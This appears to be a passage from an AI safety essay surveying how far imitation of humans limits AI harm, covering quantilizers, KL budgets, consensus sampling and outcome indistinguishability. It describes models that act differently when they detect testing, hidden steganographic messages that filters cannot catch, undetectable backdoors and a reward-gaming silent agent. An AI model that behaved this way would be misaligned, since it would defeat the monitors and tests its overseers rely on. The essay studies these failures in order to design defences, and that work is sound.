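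### Harm that takes too much computation to see

An efficient filter can fail even when nobody holds a secret. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that read an AI system's answers and block the harmful ones. They assume that certain puzzles take a long time to solve, however many machines work on them in parallel. Under that assumption, they prove that for every language model there is a second model, about as fast, whose answers are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model.

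If the first model accurately imitates a person, the second is almost as hard to tell from that person, yet its answers are harmful. The transfer proof doesn't apply because the measure of harm represents how the world responds, and computing it would exceed any allowed distinguisher's budget. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure. Ball and colleagues take this to suggest that sometimes the only way to judge an action is to carry it out.

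In the theorem, whoever builds the second model also chooses the measure of harm, whereas real harms aren't chosen to suit a model. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every conceivable model and harm, but it gives no reason to think that a particular filter will miss bomb recipes. Ball and colleagues also prove that, for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. They argue that a filter is only worth having if it is faster than the model, since otherwise people could use the filter in place of the model.

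They admit that their models behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them. Their example is the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that people had seen as a theoretical edge case. This is a good reason to take such results seriously. But the theft happened because someone wanted the money, and an imitator needs some comparable cause to do anything similar.

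### Delayed harm is different

Many harms that people call undetectable would show up in a longer record. Suppose an imitator of a bank clerk works honestly for 399 days and empties an account on the 400th. A distinguisher that sees only the first year can't detect the theft, but one that sees all 400 days has an advantage of almost 1. Roko wrote that nothing more needs saying about a clone that behaves indistinguishably from its human, and a commenter on his essay asked, "for how long?" Similarly, a record of one fund manager's trades won't show that 10,000 copies sell on the same day, but a record of all the copies will.

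The preprint *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses "normative indistinguishability" for the case where two different accounts of a model's aims lead to identical distributions of everything an evaluator can observe. Its main theorem is that a finite test can't determine which account is true if the model can respond to signs that it is being tested. The result is less deep than the term suggests, because it follows almost at once from the assumptions, one of which is that two such policies agree on everything tested and differ elsewhere.

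In a toy example, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half the layouts in real use do. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. Another thousand layouts with guardrails would not help the evaluator tell the two agents apart, but a few without them would probably be enough. Santos-Grueiro also trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters that complied perfectly when its input explicitly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit.

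Santos-Grueiro gives a bound that is more useful than the theorem. Let I be the information, in nats, that a model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test or in real use. The total variation distance between its behavior in the two settings is at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the distance is at most 0.1. If the inputs fully reveal the setting, I is ln 2 (about 0.693) and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. An evaluator can therefore limit this kind of difference by making tests resemble real use, without knowing what the model would do.

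That remedy doesn't help with the secret key, because the imitator hands out keys in exactly the same way in tests and in use, which leaves no difference to limit. Eve does the damage elsewhere. If she steals money, a transcript that included the bank's records would eventually show the theft, but only after the loss. If she only reads other people's files, the harm may never appear in any transcript.

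### Would an imitator do this unprompted?

Ordinary word choices won't hide a message by accident. The chance that 200 of them decrypt to a particular 200-bit message is 2^−200. So something has to select for the message, and a process that only rewards similarity to a person doesn't do that.

The scheme under discussion rewarded an AI both for succeeding at a task and for passing as human to a second AI. Christiano replied that the lesson from steganography hardly mattered unless there was a good reason to include the first reward. Developers could instead have the AI imitate only people who had succeeded at the task. The second AI would then catch any failure, because none of the human examples would include one, and the imitator would have no separate reward for results.

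He also saw a weaker version of the problem that remains after this change. Training to fool a discriminator neither rewards nor punishes a difference that the discriminator can't detect, and he would have preferred some positive pressure to do only what people care about. In the seeded key example, training gives the same reward for a key from a well-kept source of randomness as for one from a seed in a log file, so the software will use whichever is more convenient.

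The stronger worry also remains for most current systems, because developers reward them for results. Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing model, for example, was rewarded for correct code that looked human. If a hidden message ever helped earn such a reward, for instance by letting two copies coordinate, training would favor it and the discriminator couldn't penalize it. Nothing suggests that their model did this. But the argument that an imitator has no motive applies only to pure imitation, and ARC's primes show how strongly a search for results can favor a rare fake.

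ARC suggests one way to use the difference between accidental and deliberate tampering. People could harden sensors until accidental tampering is unlikely. Any plan that tampered successfully would then have to come from a process aimed at tampering, and it might be possible to recognize that process even if the prediction alone didn't reveal the tampering. ARC considers both steps challenging, especially recognizing the process.

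### Looking inside the imitator

The definition can't let the distinguisher see an imitator's internal state, because a person has no activations to compare. An inspector can still examine that state for hidden behavior as a separate check. In the secret key example, an inspector who reads the running program finds that the key came from G(s) and can insist on physical randomness instead. However, the inspector can't tell from the program whether Eve also has s.

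Hidden messages are harder to inspect for, although the imitator must have the message in some form before encrypting it. *Informed oversight* suggests letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes and so use all the information the agent had. But Arbital notes that the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind is built. Seeing billions of numbers does not by itself provide that understanding.

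How much full access reveals may also depend on who put the hidden behavior there. A backdoor is hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, for some simple kinds of model, an attacker who trains the model can insert a backdoor that even distinguishers able to read the entire model can miss. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that a secret key gives no such cryptographic protection against an inspector with full access if the attacker only corrupted the training data. A developer who trains a model in good faith on doubtful data is therefore in a better position than a customer who buys a finished model from a stranger.

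Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that safety has to involve its internals. Their theorems support the first claim better than the second, because they don't show that access to the internals is enough. According to ARC, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help if a good test exists but we have no way to train it, whereas if no efficient algorithm can distinguish tampering from honest success, understanding the model won't reveal which of the two it has predicted.

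## What stronger conditions would limit rare or hidden harm?

An advantage of ε lets an imitator exceed the human's rate of any harm by ε, which is no protection against a harm that the human causes once in a billion decisions. A density-ratio bound limits the factor instead of the difference. It guarantees that the imitator M takes every action a at most c times as often as the human H does:

M(a) ≤ c × H(a)

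Summing this bound over all the actions in an event E gives Pr[M does E] ≤ c × Pr[H does E]. With c = 100, if H does E with probability one in 10^9, M does it with probability at most one in 10^7. If H never does E, neither does M.

The inequality doesn't depend on distinguishers, so it also covers harms that no efficient test can detect, such as the secret key computed from a leaked seed. If H makes 256-bit keys by tossing coins, M can't give any key a probability above 100 × 2^−256, and even an eavesdropper who knows everything about M except its coin tosses has at most that chance of guessing the key. But a tester can't tell from transcripts whether M obeys the bound, so developers have to ensure that it does through how they build the system.

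### Choosing from the best of what a person would do

Jessica Taylor proposed such a construction, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Taylor worked, summarizes it. Suppose a person manages an investment fund, and a program scores trading plans by expected profit. A 0.01-quantilizer ranks the plans the person might choose by score and keeps the top 1%, weighting each plan by how often the person would choose it. It then picks one of those plans at random, using the same weights. Each plan in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it would be if the person chose, and the others get probability zero.

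In general, a q-quantilizer gives each action a probability Q(a) of at most H(a)/q. Let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which can't be negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (H(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × (H's expected harm)

This bound holds even if the score is badly wrong. If the score left out market crashes entirely, the quantilizer would still cause them at most 100 times as often as the person would.

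A 0.01-quantilizer fails the indistinguishability test. A distinguisher that outputs "AI" whenever it sees a top-1% plan is right about all of the quantilizer's plans and wrong about only 1% of H's, an advantage of 0.99. The quantilizer can therefore exceed the limit on ability that indistinguishability imposes. If H solves each of a set of hard mathematics problems in 5% of attempts and the score recognizes correct answers, the quantilizer solves all of them. On problems that H solves once in a million attempts, it succeeds at most once in 10,000.

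Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on expected harm gets a higher expected score. Carey (2019) restates the argument in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If nobody knows which actions carry the hidden harm, all of it might be in the action whose probability a strategy has raised by the largest ratio, so the worst case depends on that ratio. An agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unusual actions has no such cap on expected harm. *When to use quantilization* points out that these agents tend to settle on one action, which might be the harmful one.

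The factor of 1/q gives little protection against mistakes that people make often. Suppose a doctor forgets to mention a side effect in 1% of appointments, and the score rewards short appointments. A 0.01-quantilizer can make a behavior up to 100 times as likely, so it may forget every time. Carey also requires a limit on benefits that the score doesn't measure. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, a person's average may be acceptable only because the good cancels the bad, and a quantilizer might select the bad and leave out the good. Only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

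Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score for a hopping robot leg was how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learning agent trained on this score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than such agents on all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only on the hopping task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. This is modest support from small networks that only approximated the distribution the theorem covers, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

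### Where the human's distribution comes from

A developer could run a quantilizer without a model of the human by asking a person for 100 independent plans and using the best one. The chance that a given plan is chosen is at most 100 times the chance that the person would propose it, which is the same kind of bound a quantilizer gives. But each decision then takes 100 times as much human work.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a less demanding method. Developers train a language model on human text, ask it how a good person would do the task, sample many answers and keep the best. Selecting the best fraction q adds log₂(1/q) bits of selection and takes about 1/q samples, so 20 bits takes about a million samples. According to the post, this probably can't compete with simply using a larger model. A commenter suggested training a second model on the selected answers to save computation,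 but then the bound on harm holds only as far as the second model copies them accurately.

The model's errors are a bigger problem than the cost. As an earlier section showed, a model within a total variation distance of 0.001 from the human could cause a catastrophe about once in 1,000 decisions, even if the human would almost never cause it. A 0.01-quantilizer built on that model could cause it once in 10. Selection may also favor these errors. The post raises the concern that sampling further from ordinary behavior will eventually produce a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant biologist, and such an AI might well score higher than any real biologist. A useful guarantee requires a bound on the density ratio between the model and the human. If the model gives every action at most twice the human's probability, the quantilizer gives every action at most 200 times the human's probability.

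The bound also weakens when a task has several steps. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten steps, and at each step H would take the harmful option one time in ten. H completes the plan once in 10^10 attempts. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses each step separately completes it every time if the score favors the harmful options, even though H would take each of those options 10% of the time. The factors of 1/q multiply, so the factor for T steps is q^−T. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but each sample must then be a complete run of the task by a person or an accurate model. Running many separate tasks is less dangerous, since the expected harm only adds up. At a rate of 10^−7 per decision, a million decisions cause 0.1 catastrophes on average, compared with 0.001 for the human. MIRI lists repeated games as one of the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

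### Limits on average surprise

Developers keep today's language models close to a purely predictive base model by training each new model to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence from that model to the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the optimal model's probability of each answer is the base model's probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no answer becomes more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. At β = 0.05, the limit rises to about 485 million.

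*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that KL penalties and quantilizers correspond to measures from the same family. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio M(a)/H(a) over M's actions, while the quantilizer corresponds to the logarithm of the largest ratio.

The average is much more permissive about rare events. Suppose an event has probability 10^−9 under H, and M raises it to ½ while keeping everything else in proportion. The KL divergence from M to H is

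½ ln(0.5 / 10^−9) + ½ ln(0.5 / (1 − 10^−9)) ≈ 10.01 − 0.35 ≈ 9.7 nats

A budget of 10 nats for a whole episode allows M to do something about half the time even if H does it only once in a billion episodes. Over 1,000 tokens, that budget averages 0.01 nats per token, which would look like very close imitation. M would need 20.7 nats to make the event certain. The budget for the whole episode would have to be below about 4 × 10^−7 nats to limit the event's probability to one in 10^7, as the 0.01-quantilizer does.

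A KL limit does better against hidden messages. If a person's choice of synonyms is random, each hidden bit uses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so a limit of 10 nats allows about 14 bits. Handing out one fixed 256-bit key would take 177 nats. And no finite limit permits M to do something H never does. This is why Cohen and colleagues prefer the KL divergence to total variation distance as a training limit. They prove that when an agent maximizes reward within a fixed total variation distance, only reward-optimal actions become more likely. An optimizer with ε = 0.001 would therefore use all of it on whatever scores best, even if that is a catastrophe.

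### The gap between the model and the person

Developers can't measure how far an agent's behavior is from a trusted person's, only how far it is from a model of that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, shows how much this matters. Suppose the person never does X, but the base model is uncertain about this and gives X a probability of 0.5%. An agent that copies the base model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite divergence from the person.

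Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every program that might describe the person, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that fits the person's behavior so far, there is a slightly longer one that behaves the same way until some unprecedented event, then switches to maximizing reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so if the second program is 30 bits longer, it keeps at least 2^−30, or about one in 10^9, of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event, diverge from the imitator by about 21 nats once, and pursue reward from then on with almost no further divergence.

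The agent needs a new event that is easy to describe, and such events run out only extremely slowly as training data grows. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge as the theorem's main limitation. The theorem still shows that better prediction alone won't fix the problem.

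An experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model, tested for the same effect. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, the unmodified model played the student, and the agent earned reward according to how positive another program rated the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, the student said nothing back, and the agent received half the maximum reward each time. With 10 nats, it did this less reliably. In both cases, it used most of its budget in the first few turns, much as the theorem predicts.

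A larger language model judged the unmodified model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Lengthening the conversations under the same total budget left fewer nats per token but did not make silence less common. Since e^10 is about 22,000, an agent within 10 nats of real conversations could consistently fall silent only if roughly one teacher in 22,000 did so, which Cohen and colleagues find implausible. The agent had therefore probably moved further from real people's behavior than its budget suggests.

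The experiment used one small environment and a handful of runs, and a silent teacher is far from catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues also say that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behavior is simple to describe. On their paper's LessWrong page, one reader suggested also applying the penalty to summaries of the conversation, since a silent lesson looks far stranger in summary than word by word. That might help against this kind of behavior, but nobody there reported trying it.

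### Asking when unsure

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three explanations assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to the person approving a payment, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 to the person refusing it. The imitator approves with probability 0.2, refuses with probability 0.4, and asks the person with the remaining probability of 0.4.

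If the set of explanations includes the true one, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A limit on the agent's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on its divergence from the person. So if the person would never do X, an agent with a finite limit never does X, however novel the situation. Cohen and colleagues call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

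The person must be available to answer the imitator's questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved in earlier work that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over infinite time, so the probability of asking exceeds 10% only a finite number of times. But the imitator may need a very large set of explanations to be confident that the set includes the true one, and a larger set leads to more disagreement and more questions early on.

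Nobody has a practical algorithm for this. The set ranges over all programs, and Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained in a way that reflects the idea. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation.

Even a perfect version would only restore the KL limit relative to the real person, and 9.7 nats would still allow an even chance of an event that has a one-in-10^9 chance under the person's behavior. A quantilizer based on the cautious imitator would do better. The imitator's probabilities are never above the person's, so the quantilizer's are never above 1/q times the person's. This would limit both rare harm and errors in the model, but it would have the same computational problem.

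### Agreement among several models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, get a density-ratio bound without a model of a person. They assume that somebody has k models, that at least s of them are safe, and that nobody knows which. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a model at random and sample an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this answer.
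3. Accept the answer with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it is rejected, try again, up to R times in total, and then abstain.

Suppose three models, two of them safe, give an answer probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in a million. The algorithm divides the average of the two lowest probabilities by the average of all three, so it accepts the answer with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If the third model instead gives a planted answer a probability of 0.3, while the others still give it 1 and 2 in a million, the algorithm accepts that answer about once in 67,000 times.

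In each round, the chance that the algorithm samples and accepts a given answer is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which is at most the average over the safe models. Over R rounds, the algorithm is therefore at most R times as likely to return any given answer as the safe models are on average. If the safe models produce something harmful once in 10^9 answers and R is 10, the algorithm does so at most once in 10^8.

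Nobody has to recognize or define the harmful answers. A judge can't tell whether a picture contains an encrypted message, but the model that hid the message gives that exact picture a far higher probability than the other models do. Kalai and colleagues show that an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is about 3.5 for R = 10. But leaks add up over repeated use, so 20 answers could reveal a credit card number.

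How often the algorithm abstains depends on the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10. Lowering this bound to 1% takes R = 44, which also raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' rate. Long answers are the main difficulty. The overlap between ordinary language models may shrink exponentially with answer length, so the method suits yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas much better than essays.

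Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available model. One of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in each image, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 such images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The setup also favored the method, since the two ordinary sources were the same model and overlapped completely. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not that two companies' models would overlap enough for it to be useful.

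*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. After R rejections, half the time it returns one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover those answers.

The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that s of the k models are safe. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the backdoor in more than k − s models, which is hard. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many companies' models, and the earlier evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes also suggests that models may fail together. Whoever runs the algorithm must also do the sampling and compute the probabilities directly, because a dishonest supplier could report ordinary probabilities for a planted answer. A person can't be one of the k models, because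 nobody can compute how likely a person is to give a particular answer.

### Tests that see outcomes

A ratio bound avoids testing altogether. One could instead give the test more to look at. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, do this for programs that predict, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of surviving five years. A tester receives a patient's file and an outcome, either what really happened or the result of a weighted coin toss that uses the program's prediction. The predictor p meets the definition if, for every tester A in some class,

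|Pr[A(patient, real outcome) = 1] − Pr[A(patient, simulated outcome) = 1]| ≤ ε

The tester may know more than this. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing the program and define four levels of access:

- The board sees only files and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each patient.
- It can also ask for predictions about other patients, real or invented.
- It can read the program's code.

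The second level is closely related to multicalibration. Among the patients whom the program gives a 70% chance of survival, about 70% must survive, both overall and within every group that the board can efficiently pick out. A predictor that meets either of the first two levels always exists, however complicated the real world is, and its size is at most about 1/ε² times the size of the tests. For ε = 0.01, this is a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants. For the third and fourth levels, the known construction grows exponentially in 1/ε², and Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that no construction can keep this growth polynomial. They take this as scientific support for letting auditors query risk-prediction programs that courts use, since checking historical predictions alone is a weaker test.

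A program can meet the definition without making the best possible predictions. Suppose half of patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient procedure can tell from their files which are which. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival then meets the definition. Someone with secret information that separates the two groups could still exploit the difference, just as an eavesdropper who knows the seed can exploit a key that looks random.

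For a system that acts, the closest equivalent is a transcript that also records what happened after each action, once with M in charge and once with H. The distinguisher can then check any recorded outcome, such as whether unemployment passed 10%, even if simulating the economy would exceed its computing budget.

Observing those outcomes is much harder for a system that acts than for one that predicts. Dwork and colleagues can use old medical files, because a prediction made today doesn't change whether a past patient survived. An action does change what happens next, so testing M requires putting it in charge and waiting for the results, ideally with cases assigned to M or H at random. The test itself could therefore cause a disaster. The bound is again additive, so it can still allow disasters rarer than ε. The test also depends on instruments to record outcomes accurately, and the system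 may be able to tamper with them.

The four levels of access carry over better if the AI predicts the consequences of its own actions. Testers could then compare the real outcomes with outcomes drawn from its predictions. Reading the code wouldn't reveal which outcomes were real, because the same code accompanies both. This avoids the problem that testers can inspect an imitator's internal states but not a person's. But a system could pass by accurately predicting terrible results, so a person would still have to read the predictions and decide what to allow.

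### Many copies

| Condition | Rare harm | Correlated copies | Undetectable harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | At most 1/q times the human's rate | Not limited | At most 1/q times the human's rate | An accurate distribution of human behavior, and about 1/q samples per choice |
| KL budget | Ruled out only if the base model never does it, or if the budget is minute | Not limited | A budget of 10 nats allows about 14 hidden bits | Low, and already common practice |
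| KL budget with a cautious imitator | Ruled out if the human never does it | Not limited | As above, but measured from the human | A person on call, and an algorithm that nobody has |
| Consensus sampling | At most R times the safe models' average | Not limited across separate answers | At most R times the safe models' average | Several models that overlap, and abstentions |
| Outcome indistinguishability | Up to ε more than the human's rate | Covered if each record includes the whole group | Covered only if the harm shows in the recorded outcome | Real outcomes, including bad ones |

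These conditions do least about correlated copies, and a quantilizer can make the problem worse. The earlier example had 10,000 fund managers who panic and sell on 1% of days. If a 0.01-quantilizer replaces each manager, then on a day when the score ranks selling above everything else, selling fills the top 1% for every copy. All 10,000 copies sell, and none exceeds its limit of 100 times the human rate. Giving each copy its own random numbers doesn't help, because the copies share the score.

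A ratio bound on the whole group would prevent this. The developer would have to quantilize over complete days of trading by 10,000 people, so that everyone selling at once is at most 100 times as likely as it is among people. Each decision would then require simulating about 100 days of trading by the whole group, and the simulation would have to reproduce how people influence each other as well as how each behaves alone.
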